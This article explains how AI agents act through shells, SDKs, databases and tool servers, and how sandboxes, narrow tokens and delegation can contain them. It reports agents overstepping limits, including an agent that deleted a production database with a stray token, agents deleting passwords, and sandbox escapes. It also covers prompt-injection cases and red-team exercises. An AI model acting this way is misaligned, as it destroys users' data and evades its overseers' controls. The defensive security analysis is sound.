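# Securing the channels through which AI agents act: shell, SDKs, databases, framework tools and tool servers

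## How does an AI agent act on a computer, and where can things go wrong?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, turns that text into actions such as changing a file or refunding a payment. It runs the model in a loop, passes on the model's requests and returns the results. Each request takes effect through a channel, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands) or a database connection, and every channel has its own permissions and its own history of security failures. Securing an agent largely means deciding what may pass through these channels and finding a place to check it before it takes effect.

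An AI support agent at a company that sells subscriptions might read customers' tickets, look up their accounts in a customer database, run small scripts (to compare two invoices, for example) and call an outside billing service that can issue refunds. The company would have an ordinary reason for granting each of these abilities, and a human support worker would have most of them too.

### From the model's output to the effect

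Suppose a customer writes in about a double charge in March. The harness puts the ticket into the prompt, along with the company's instructions and a list of tools, which are functions the model may request. The list gives each tool's name, description and required argument format. Under the contract that Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes for developers building on the Claude models, the model never runs anything itself. It emits a tool call, a structured block containing a tool's name and arguments. Emitting this block does not change any account. The harness reads the block, runs the operation and sends the output back with the next request. The model then either requests another tool or writes its answer.

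The pause between request and execution is the obvious place for a check. *Code as Agent Harness*, a 2026 paper on coding agents, lists measures a harness can take there: permission checks, policy rules, argument validation and a stop for human approval. The request is also easiest to read at this point, since it names a function, a customer number and an amount.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Codex harness appends every tool call and its output to the prompt, then sends the full prompt to the model again. One turn, from the user's message to the final reply, can include hundreds of tool calls, so a person who reads only the reply learns little about what the agent did.

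Anthropic runs web search, page fetching and one kind of code execution on its own servers, and may repeat the loop several times before the developer's software gets a response. The harness usually receives the record of those actions only after they have finished.

### Why one call can have many effects

Suppose the model now issues a command to run a script that reconciles the March invoices. The harness receives only that one short command, but the script may read a password from a configuration file, open its own connection to the database, call the billing service for forty customers and start a background process that keeps running after the script finishes. The harness gets back only what the script prints, which could be the single word "done".

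*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that enforces rules on agents from inside the operating system, gives an example of how an agent can bypass a rule. A project may forbid an agent to commit code (record it in the project's history) before the tests have passed. A check on tool calls will catch the agent if it requests the commit directly, but will miss the same commit inside a script that the agent wrote earlier, because the harness handles requests and cannot observe what a tool does once it has started. Scripts are only one such route, and *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) counts 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect.

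Protections can cover only some of an agent's tools. Codex's sandbox enforces limits on the files and network that a program can reach, but according to Bolin it covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools from outside servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, have to enforce their own limits.

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, usefully distinguishes what someone persuades a model to decide from what happens when the decision reaches the operating system. A well-behaved model can still do damage if nothing constrains its actions. Rashidi also argues that an attacker who has taken over the model gains nothing if the execution layer blocks the action. This somewhat overstates the protection, because the execution layer can block only what it can recognise as wrong, and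 a refund to the wrong customer looks very similar to a correct one.

### The channels and the authority behind them

The channels differ in what they carry, and even more in whose authority the agent acts under when using them. Agents mix channels freely, though, and the boundaries blur. For example, a script can contain a database query.

| Channel | What it carries | Authority it usually holds | In the support agent |
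|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Commands going out; printed output and errors coming back | Everything open to the operating-system account that runs it: files, network, any credentials within reach | Scripts that compare invoices |
| SDK (software development kit, a library for calling a service) | Requests to an online service and its replies | Whatever the stored key or token permits, often for the whole company | Calls to the billing service |
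| Database connection | Queries and changes going out; rows coming back | The rights of the database account, whoever the request concerns | Customer look-ups |
| Framework tool (a function that the agent's own software runs) | A function name and arguments; a result | Often the full rights of the harness process | Reading a ticket |
| Tool server | Structured calls to a separate program; results and tool descriptions | The server's own credentials, plus the user's account if it runs locally | A help-desk vendor's search tool, if the company adds one |
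| Graphical screen | Clicks and keystrokes going out; screenshots coming back | Every session in which the user has already logged in | An old refund page with no programming interface |

Everything in the authority column stays the same no matter who wrote the ticket. The billing key, for example, works equally well whether the request began with a support manager or a stranger.

The table's second column covers data moving in both directions, and it is easy to forget the data coming in to the agent. A ticket is plainly text from outside, but the database holds outside text too. The "company name" field on an account contains whatever the customer typed when signing up, perhaps two years ago. Script output, error messages and the words in a screenshot also end up in the prompt, where they can affect the agent's next decision. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026)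 therefore treats tool results as part of an agent's perception, alongside the user's messages. Even a read-only channel is less safe than it sounds, because the text it returns can lead the agent to change a record through another channel.

### Hostile text, bad tools and the agent's own mistakes

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. An attacker could do the same to the support agent by including a sentence in a ticket that asks the agent for somebody else's records.

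The post's title draws a comparison with an older attack on websites, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent that attack with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text separately so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. Language models offer no such separation, because they process the whole prompt as one sequence and predict what comes next. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by labelling the untrusted parts or training a model to give them less weight. David C thinks the weakness may never go away entirely, and suggests designing for the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For the support agent, that means assuming that a very angry customer could use the billing key directly.

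Harm can also start with the tool. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, a 2026 design paper, compares tools with system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, but notes that tools may appear, change or vanish while the agent is running. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how a malicious skill, an add-on that extends what an agent can do, can replace a trusted tool with a compromised one, so the agent's usual request now runs a different operation. Even without an attacker, a refund function that retries after a slow reply may pay the customer twice, and the log of the model's requests will still look correct.

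An agent can also make mistakes or exceed its task when nothing it reads is malicious and its tools are sound. Asked to fix a duplicate charge, the support agent might also cancel a subscription that looks unused. In a survey of 39 papers, Rashidi cites measurements of agents taking benign actions that nobody had requested, at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. Most of these actions presumably hurt no one, but the figure suggests that overreach is common enough to plan for, and Rashidi found no access-control paper in the survey that addressed it. Steinder and Franke add that models cannot be relied on to find and fix their own mistakes, and that many of an agent's actions, such as sending an email or completing a payment, are hard to undo.

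These causes are worth distinguishing because a defence against one may do nothing about the others. Even a perfect detector of hostile text would not have stopped the double refund, and checking where a tool came from would not have prevented the subscription from being cancelled. A daily cap on refunds limits the loss whatever the cause, which is a good argument for controls that restrict the effects of an agent's actions.

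The kinds of harm have changed less than the ways they come about. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and denial of use to people entitled to it. The support agent could cause all three: it could show one customer another's address, alter a balance, or lock up the database with a badly written query. They also warned that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system, which an agent nearly always is.

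### What older computer security already knew

A confused deputy is a program that holds legitimate authority and mistakenly uses it for someone who lacks it. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* introduced the name with a "nearly true" story about a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

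According to Hardy, the fault arose because the compiler had two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own special permission, and no way to specify which one it was using. The remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user can then pass on only the access they already have.

The support agent is in the compiler's position because it acts on a customer's words while holding the company's credentials. Hardy's remedy is harder to apply here, though. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output in separate operations, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model's request for a refund comes out of the entire prompt at once, and nothing in the request records which sentence led to it. This is roughly why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". The same post includes a rule from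 an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The support agent could then look up the ticket writer's own invoices and nobody else's. The rule is sound, but it would also stop the agent from issuing refunds, since customers cannot refund themselves, and refunds are a good part of the reason for having the agent.

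Least privilege, the more familiar principle, is Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They valued it mainly for limiting the damage from accident or error, so it applies to an agent's mistakes as well as to attacks on it. But the job is hard to know in advance. Steinder and Franke object that if an agent finds and calls services as it reasons, the company cannot fix its permissions at deployment. This is only partly true of the support agent. Nobody can predict the next ticket, but the company can safely assume that no ticket will require deleting the customer table.

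Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder drew two consequences that bear on agents: the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and designers should distrust schemes that save time by remembering an earlier approval. They also recommended fail-safe defaults, under which access is denied unless there is a reason to grant it. A mistake in a list of permitted actions tends to block something useful, so someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions tends to let something through, possibly for years.

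The mechanism that is supposed to enforce these protections is the reference monitor, which Anderson (1972) described in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the user may do. The study was concerned with a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can write programs freely, which roughly describes an agent under prompt injection. It required that nobody can tamper with the mechanism, that every access goes through it, and that it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

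Anderson then checked GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against them. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But when the program needed to read or write data, the supervisor, the core of the operating system, did so on its behalf, mostly with that restriction switched off. Treating the supervisor as part of the security mechanism did not help, because it and its supporting software had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely. A harness that approves a tool call and then starts an unconfined script has much the same gap, because the script acts after the check, with the full authority of the account that runs it.

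## What are the risks when an agent can run shell commands?

A script can do so much after it is approved because it runs through the shell. Most of the support agent's tools have one job and named arguments, and a programmer decided in advance what each could do. The shell tool takes a single string, which can start any program on the machine, feed one program's output into another, or run a file the agent wrote earlier. A company that gives its agent a shell to compare invoices also gives it access to the backup tool and the software installer, whether or not anyone considered them.

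Programs that an agent starts from the shell run under the account of whoever launched the agent. On a developer's laptop, that account usually gives them access to years of documents and the saved keys of other tools. A person needs such broad access to use the computer, but nobody decided that an agent should have it.

A command's effect also depends on much that its text doesn't show. The same command to delete everything in the current folder is harmless in a temporary folder but disastrous one level up. A command that runs a project's tests will run whatever the test files contain, including anything the agent changed in them earlier. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, distinguishes permission rules, which check a command's text before it runs, from operating system limits, which hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". Lists of forbidden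 commands often fail. Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 such lists from public code, which found between 69.0% and 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of weakness.

### Agents that do more than the user asked

Rashidi's figure of 17.1% for unrequested actions comes from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave coding agents harmless tasks in small prepared folders and recorded whether each agent crossed a predefined boundary. They call an action overeager if the request did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changed something or read from a sensitive place, such as a folder of stored keys. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that holds two project files, two pieces of obvious rubbish and an old-looking backup with the only copy of some production passwords. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask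 about the rest, but three of the four agent products tested deleted the passwords.

The 17.1% comes from Claude Code running the GLM-4.6 model on 76 tasks. Each task had two versions, one of which included an extra paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to touch. The agent overstepped its limits in 13 runs without the paragraph and in none with it. Qu and colleagues suspect that an agent given such a paragraph matches its actions to the wording instead of working out the boundaries for itself, so a safety test that spells out the limits may make the agent look safer than it is.

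The rate can also be higher than 17.1%: on the main set of 500 tasks, Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model overstepped in 27.7% of runs. The same model overstepped in only 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands, an open-source agent that asks before continuing. Across the three models the researchers tried in every product, OpenHands stayed between 0.2% and 4.5%, while Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI ranged from 5.4% to 27.7%. OpenHands also finished slightly more of its tasks than Claude Code (74.8% against 69.9%), though its figures exclude runs that timed out, which may make it look better than it is.

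These rates don't show how often agents would cause trouble in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only tasks in which a reckless agent would fall into a trap. The effect of the missing paragraph also shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 when they varied the tasks more widely, and the models are older than those now on sale. The gap between products is a more reliable finding, because Qu and colleagues held the model and the tasks fixed. It suggests that the harness matters at least as much as the model, which helps defenders because they can change a harness much more easily.

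TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, from September 2026, relays a developer's claim on Reddit that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The evidence is thin, because this is one user's account and the post has since disappeared. If the numbers are right, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, and a person watching the screen would have had little chance to step in.

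### Flaws in the agents' own software

An attacker may not need to persuade the model if the harness has an ordinary bug. Rashidi used the US National Vulnerability Database to confirm four flaws, all now fixed. One was in runc, a program that starts containers (isolated environments for running software). It let a specially built container reach the host machine's files. The flaw predates coding agents, but many of their sandboxes use runc. Another flaw let attackers inject commands through GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio.

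The remaining two were in Claude Code, which asks users whether they trust a folder when they first open it. In versions before 1.0.111, code from the project could run before the user answered. A later flaw, fixed in version 2.0.65, let a malicious project send out data, including the user's Anthropic keys, also before the user answered. Anthropic's May 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* attributes three reports of this kind to Claude Code processing the project's settings before it asked about trust. Anthropic fixed this by delaying that processing until the user accepts. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, this was a failure of complete mediation, because some actions ran before the check.

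Pwn2Own is a contest in which security researchers win money by breaking into widely used products on stage. For its Berlin event in May 2026, the organiser, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, introduced a category for coding agents. Under the rules that Rashidi quotes, an attack had to work through normal use, such as an agent opening a web page or a project that the contestant controlled. Attacks that only made a model produce bad output, or that needed the agent to be in an unsafe mode, did not count. Childs (2026) posted the results day by day in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, and the totals are as follows.

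| Target | Attempts | Succeeded with a new flaw | Succeeded with a known flaw | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Desktop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the eleven attempts succeeded. It is little comfort to Anthropic that some of the flaws were already known, because the attacks using them still worked on stage. One of those attacks, against Claude Desktop, took place on the second day, when Childs also recorded both successful attacks on Cursor. At the close, Childs reported that the contest had paid $1,298,250 for 47 new flaws, but only $205,000 of that went to attacks in this category. The rest went to attacks on targets such as Windows and Microsoft Exchange.

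The organisers are withholding technical details until the disclosure period ends. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) names two causes that the agents share. The developer tools they run on have gained capabilities over the years that become liabilities when an agent uses them, and the agents ask users to accept risks they may be unable to assess.

### How a sandbox confines a command

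A sandbox enforces limits in the operating system or a virtual machine, beneath the shell, so they apply however a command is written. For example, they apply when the support agent runs its script for comparing two invoices.

The first limits concern files. The harness starts the script inside a boundary that lets it write only to one working folder and a temporary folder. If the script tries to write elsewhere, the operating system refuses and returns an ordinary error. The boundary also applies to any program the script starts, and to any programs those start. This closes part of the gap that Zheng and colleagues described, because a command buried in a script gets no more access than one the agent requests openly.

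Some sandboxes also filter a process's requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system, or block its connections to other programs on the same machine. Those connections can be dangerous because a program that manages containers usually has wide powers over the whole computer. Anthropic warns that letting a sandboxed command connect to such a program effectively gives the command access to the host.

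Egress control limits which network destinations the script can contact. On Linux, Claude Code runs a sandboxed command in an isolated network space whose only way out is a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox that checks each requested host name against a list. Most database drivers cannot use the proxy, so they fail inside the sandbox even when the host is on the list. The documentation's remedy is to run that command outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. For the support agent, the script that accesses customer records could therefore be the one that runs without the sandbox's limits.

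*Beyond permission prompts*, Anthropic's post announcing this sandbox, explains why file and network limits depend on each other. A hijacked agent could read private keys and send them out if there were no network limits, and it could escape the sandbox and regain network access if there were no file limits.

In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine set-up work but also asked it to send the user's cloud credentials to an outside address. Over 25 repeats, Claude sent them 24 times. The instructions had come from the user, so the model's defences had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped it, by keeping the credentials out of reach and blocking the outgoing request.

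### Containers and small virtual machines

A container has its own view of files and processes but shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let an attacker escape. A microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine, has its own kernel, and an attacker who controls everything inside it must still break through the software that runs the virtual machine. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs and assumes that the agent is hostile, for whatever reason, and has full control inside the sandbox. Amazon also uses microVMs to isolate customers' code on its Lambda service.

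Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but is cautious about saying the same of Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS. Seatbelt also relies on a shared kernel, but the kernel itself enforces its rules, and how it compares with a microVM depends on the attacks being considered. Virtual machines also have flaws. At Pwn2Own, a researcher broke into VMware ESXi, which runs virtual machines for many companies, and ran code across tenants. The $200,000 prize was five times the largest award for a coding agent, which gives a rough idea of the relative difficulty.

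A sandbox for current agents has to withstand deliberate and fairly skilled attempts to leave it, even when the agent only compares invoices and no outsider is involved. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox "helpfully", to finish a task. Prasakis points to the OpenAI agents that chained several vulnerabilities to get out of their sandbox and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

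Stronger isolation can make an agent less reliable and harder to monitor. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine, and any failure at start-up made the product unusable. It later moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside, so that Claude could still help the user with the error. Customers' security teams also complained that the isolation kept their software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine.

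### The sandboxes in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI

Claude Code and Codex use similar mechanisms on Mac and Linux, but their default settings differ more, according to Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | Working folder and a temporary folder | Workspace, including temporary folders |
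| Network | Empty list of hosts; a new one needs approval in the usual modes | Off; users can turn it on and add a list of hosts |
| Read-only areas inside the working folder | The agent's settings, shell start-up files, parts of Git's data | The agent's settings and Git's data |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | bubblewrap, with an optional filter on kernel requests | bubblewrap and a filter on kernel requests |
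| Windows | None, except through Windows' built-in Linux system | A sandbox of its own |

Both products protect the agent's settings because a command that could edit them might give the agent more access the next time it starts.

Claude Code's sandbox also fails open by default, so if it cannot start, for example because a component is missing, commands run without it. An optional setting makes Claude Code refuse to start instead. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, subject to the user's approval settings, though an administrator can disable these retries. These defaults are understandable because people must want to use the tool, but a company that installs Claude Code and assumes it is sandboxed may well be wrong.

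Claude Code's sandbox restricts reading less than writing. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold credentials, and Anthropic leaves users to list the ones they want to protect. One option is to give the command a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key only in requests to approved hosts. A script can then use a credential without ever holding it. OpenAI takes a simpler approach in Codex's cloud version, making secrets available during environment setup and removing them before the agent starts work.

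Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox covers only its shell tool, and Claude Code's sandbox is similarly limited. Its built-in file tools follow separate permission rules, and local tool servers run with the user's full access. For unattended work, Anthropic therefore advises running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or a wider version of the same sandbox.

OpenAI took two attempts to sandbox commands on Windows. It designed the first version to work without administrator rights and restricted where commands could write. According to InfoQ (2026), the redesign creates separate local accounts for sandboxed commands, one for offline and one for online use, and controls their network access with firewall rules. It needs more rights during installation but provides a clearer boundary afterwards.

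Prasakis places Gemini's built-in sandbox in the same broad class as those of Claude Code and Codex. Sandboxes in this class isolate programs through the operating system or a language runtime and have no separate kernel. In tests by Qu and colleagues, Gemini CLI overstepped in 10.0% to 13.1% of runs, with no significant difference between the three models.

The best-known figure for the benefit of a sandbox comes from Anthropic, which found in its own internal use that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. Fewer prompts do not prove that fewer attacks succeed, but they may still help safety indirectly, since users had been approving about 93% of prompts and were probably not reading many of them. In May 2026, Anthropic described the performance overhead as "minimal", with some file operations slightly slower.

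Most people who use coding agents seem not to sandbox them. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 users ran their agents in a sandbox. The respondents came largely from Prasakis's professional contacts and university forums, so the figure is a rough indication, though such a group might be more careful than most users.

### What a sandbox cannot judge

A sandbox only checks whether an action stays within a boundary, so it can't prevent unwanted actions inside that boundary. If the September account is accurate, the lost files were in the developer's project, where Claude Code's sandbox allows writes by default, so turning the sandbox on would probably not have saved them. A sandbox would probably not have protected the passwords in the folder that Qu and colleagues asked agents to tidy, either.

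Network limits can also miss attacks that go through a permitted destination. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own service, so that address was on its list of permitted destinations. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's workspace could lead Claude to upload other files through this address to an attacker's account. The proxy let the data through because the destination was on the list. Anthropic fixed this by adding another proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own credential. It now treats each entry on such a list as permission for everything the destination can do. It also notes that the failure was in a proxy it had written itself, and that the established isolation software had worked.

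Claude Code's standard proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it can check the host a program names but not what the program sends. Anthropic warns that allowing a large site such as GitHub can open a path for leaking data. One way to keep the list of allowed destinations short is OpenAI's policy for its own use of Codex, which allows expected destinations, blocks those OpenAI has ruled out and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, although an agent may still send sensitive data to an approved destination.

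How much a sandbox helps the support agent therefore depends on what the script needs to access. A script that compares two invoices needs one folder and no network access, and a sandbox can enforce exactly those limits. A script that also issues refunds has to reach the billing service, and once the company permits that address, the sandbox allows a $5,000 refund as well as a $5 one.

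## What are the risks when an agent calls services through SDKs and stored credentials?

Once a sandbox lets a script contact the billing service, the credential it presents determines what it can do there. Suppose the support agent writes a short program to refund the duplicate March charge. The program loads the billing company's SDK, which finds a stored key, often in a configuration file or an environment variable (a setting that a program inherits when it starts). The SDK then sends a refund request with the key over an encrypted connection. If the key is valid and permits refunds, the service issues the refund. SDKs for cloud and messaging services work in much the same way, so a few lines of code can shut down a server or text every customer.

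### Why a gateway may never see the call

A gateway, which is a proxy between an agent and its tools, can inspect a refund that the agent requests through a refund tool. It can't inspect the refund above, because the program connects directly to the billing service. At most, the gateway handles the earlier request to run the script. Removing the SDK would not help much, since an agent that can write code can build the same web request without it. Network limits would not solve this either, because a proxy like Claude Code's standard one checks only the request's destination.

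An attacker can also compromise the SDK itself. A library runs with the full access of the program that loads it, so a tampered version can copy the key and send it elsewhere. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) cites recent compromises of two widely used libraries, axios and LiteLLM, as evidence that attackers are keeping pace with agent developers.

### What the credential permits

Most stored keys are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, points out that such keys do not prove identity and tend to give broad access to the service. A company may tell its support agent to refund only duplicate charges, and the model may follow that instruction nearly every time. But the billing service receives only the request and the key, so a key that permits refunds will also work for a mistaken refund.

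The agent's real authority also includes every credential it can find. According to NIST, people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. A company could choose the support agent's own token carefully and still be exposed by an old administrator key in a file on the same machine.

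### The PocketOS deletion

Something close to this happened to PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers relied on. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

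The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging (test) environment. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. It searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the volume with a single request to Railway's API. The volume held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

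Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and had not known that it could also delete storage. Written safety rules also applied to the agent, including one against running destructive version-control commands unless the user asked. When Crane demanded an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The model generated this reply, which Crane calls a confession, after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

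The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway still could not say more than 30 hours after the deletion whether it could recover the data, but it eventually did. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quoted Crane's message of 27 April announcing the recovery, and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reported it three days later.

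In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume, but he and Crane disagree about what kinds of token Railway offered. Crane says that customers could not restrict tokens, so every token had full control. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace, a single project or one environment within a project. The token in this case covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process made that the easiest choice.

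A token confined to staging should have failed against the production volume, but Crane is still partly right. Workspace and project tokens are restricted by where they work, and Abdelwahab doesn't list one that can only change domains, which is what Crane thought he had. If the domains belonged to the live service, even a token limited to that environment might have been able to delete the service's storage.

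Crane and Abdelwahab both describe a Railway token and one request, so the different account in Smith (2026), *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, is almost certainly wrong. Smith writes that the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud and, after deleting the database, went looking for the backups. The article centres on an interview with the head of a company that sells credential management.

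The hosting platform removed the storage underneath the database, and the agent never logged in to the database itself. Database software can stop an account from deleting tables, but it checks that permission only when it receives a query, so the token's permissions were the only ones that applied. The support agent could likewise have read-only access to customer records and still destroy all of them with a cloud key.

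Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, while deletions requested through its API took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of tools. But an agent with a shell and a stray token can still call the API directly, as the agent in this incident did, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent using the server cannot "go rogue" is too strong.

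### Whose authority is the agent using?

A company can let the support agent use a manager's login, a service account (an account belonging to a program) or a credential issued for a single session. With the manager's login, the agent can do everything the manager can, and its actions are recorded as the manager's. NIST says that people now commonly share their credentials with agents, and criticizes the practice because it leaves nobody clearly accountable, which matters most for things like payments and health records. A service account separates the agent's actions from the manager's, but if another program, such as a nightly invoicing job, uses the same account, both programs' actions are recorded under it. A session credential can identify one run of the agent and expire when that run ends.

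Cloud platforms often combine long-lived accounts with temporary credentials. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) describes an arrangement on Amazon's cloud in which a long-lived user account takes on a role (a named set of permissions) and receives a temporary credential for the session. Amazon's log records each action under the credential used, so an investigator has to connect several records to find the account behind it. The paper focuses on intruders, whose requests look like a developer's routine work once they have a valid credential. An agent misusing its own credential would probably be at least as hard to spot. In its report on guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners, the trade publication Enterprise Security Tech similarly says that a compromised agent with excessive permissions could approve payments while looking legitimate in the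 audit log.

None of these credentials necessarily identifies the customer for whom the agent is acting, so the agent can still become Hardy's confused deputy.

Delegation addresses the problem by recording both the agent and the person it acts for, and by limiting what the agent may do for that person. Under OAuth, the usual standard, a server issues a token with a scope (the operations it permits), an audience (the service that should accept it) and an expiry time. Scopes are often coarse, so a token might permit "refunds" without limiting them to a particular customer. NIST points to newer standards that go further. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request permission for a more specific action, such as one refund on one invoice. Transaction Tokens aim to carry the details of the original authorisation from one agent or service to the next, so that authority shrinks with each handoff.

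Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, treats authority as separate from both the request and the approval. An action needs a grant that matches the caller, the operation and the resource, and a person's approval cannot replace a missing grant. Suppose a user has permission to read a calendar note, and the agent encounters hidden instructions to forward a secret to an outsider. The user might approve the message by mistake, but permission to read the note does not cover sending anything. The rule also allows some actions that a check on ownership alone would block, such as an assistant reading a colleague's note under a valid grant.

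Liu built two independent versions of these checks, and both blocked all 18 scripted violations while letting all 25 legitimate workflows finish. Liu designed the checks with such violations in mind, so the perfect score mostly confirms that they work as intended. A test with a live model is more informative. On 24 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking and travel environments, the DeepSeek model reached four of the attacker's goals without the checks, and both versions blocked every attacker call. Liu does not claim to cover every route, and a script that holds its own key and contacts the service directly would bypass the checks.

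### The same refund with a broad and a narrow token

Suppose a support agent needs to refund a customer's duplicate charge of $40. The company could let the agent use its regular billing key, which works for every customer and never expires. Alternatively, code outside the model's control could issue a token when the ticket opens. The token would let the agent read this customer's invoices and refund this charge once, up to $40, within ten minutes.

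| What the agent requests | With the broad key | With the narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| The $40 refund | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Another customer's invoices, because the ticket asked for them | Succeeds | Fails |
| Refunds for 500 other customers, because of a bug in a script | Succeeds | Fails |
| A new refund the next day, by someone who copied the credential | Succeeds | Fails |
| The $40 refund, when the charge was not in fact a duplicate | Succeeds | Succeeds |

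In the last row, the narrow token limits the loss but does not improve the agent's judgement. The company can presumably absorb a forty-dollar loss.

The code that issues the token must also get the customer's identity from a reliable source, such as the login used to open the ticket. If the model takes the customer number from the ticket's text, an attacker can choose whose account the token covers. With a reliable source, the token largely resolves the difficulty with Willison and Bista's rule about dropping privileges, because the agent can still issue refunds, but only on that customer's account.

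### Separate roles and short-lived credentials

A less ambitious step is to give each tool its own role. The look-up tool gets a role that can only read invoices, the refund tool gets one that can issue refunds, and the script that compares invoices gets neither. The company also has to keep the credentials apart. If everything runs under one operating-system account, the script may be able to read the refund tool's key from a file and use it to issue refunds.

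There is broad agreement that agents should also have their own identities. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity tied to verifiable facts, such as a signature of its current code and model. The system would check the identity and these facts at every critical operation, so that the company could isolate an altered agent. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises comments to NIST from companies and standards bodies, including Okta, Cloudflare and the OpenID Foundation, which asked for unique credentials, narrow permissions and revocation at machine speed.

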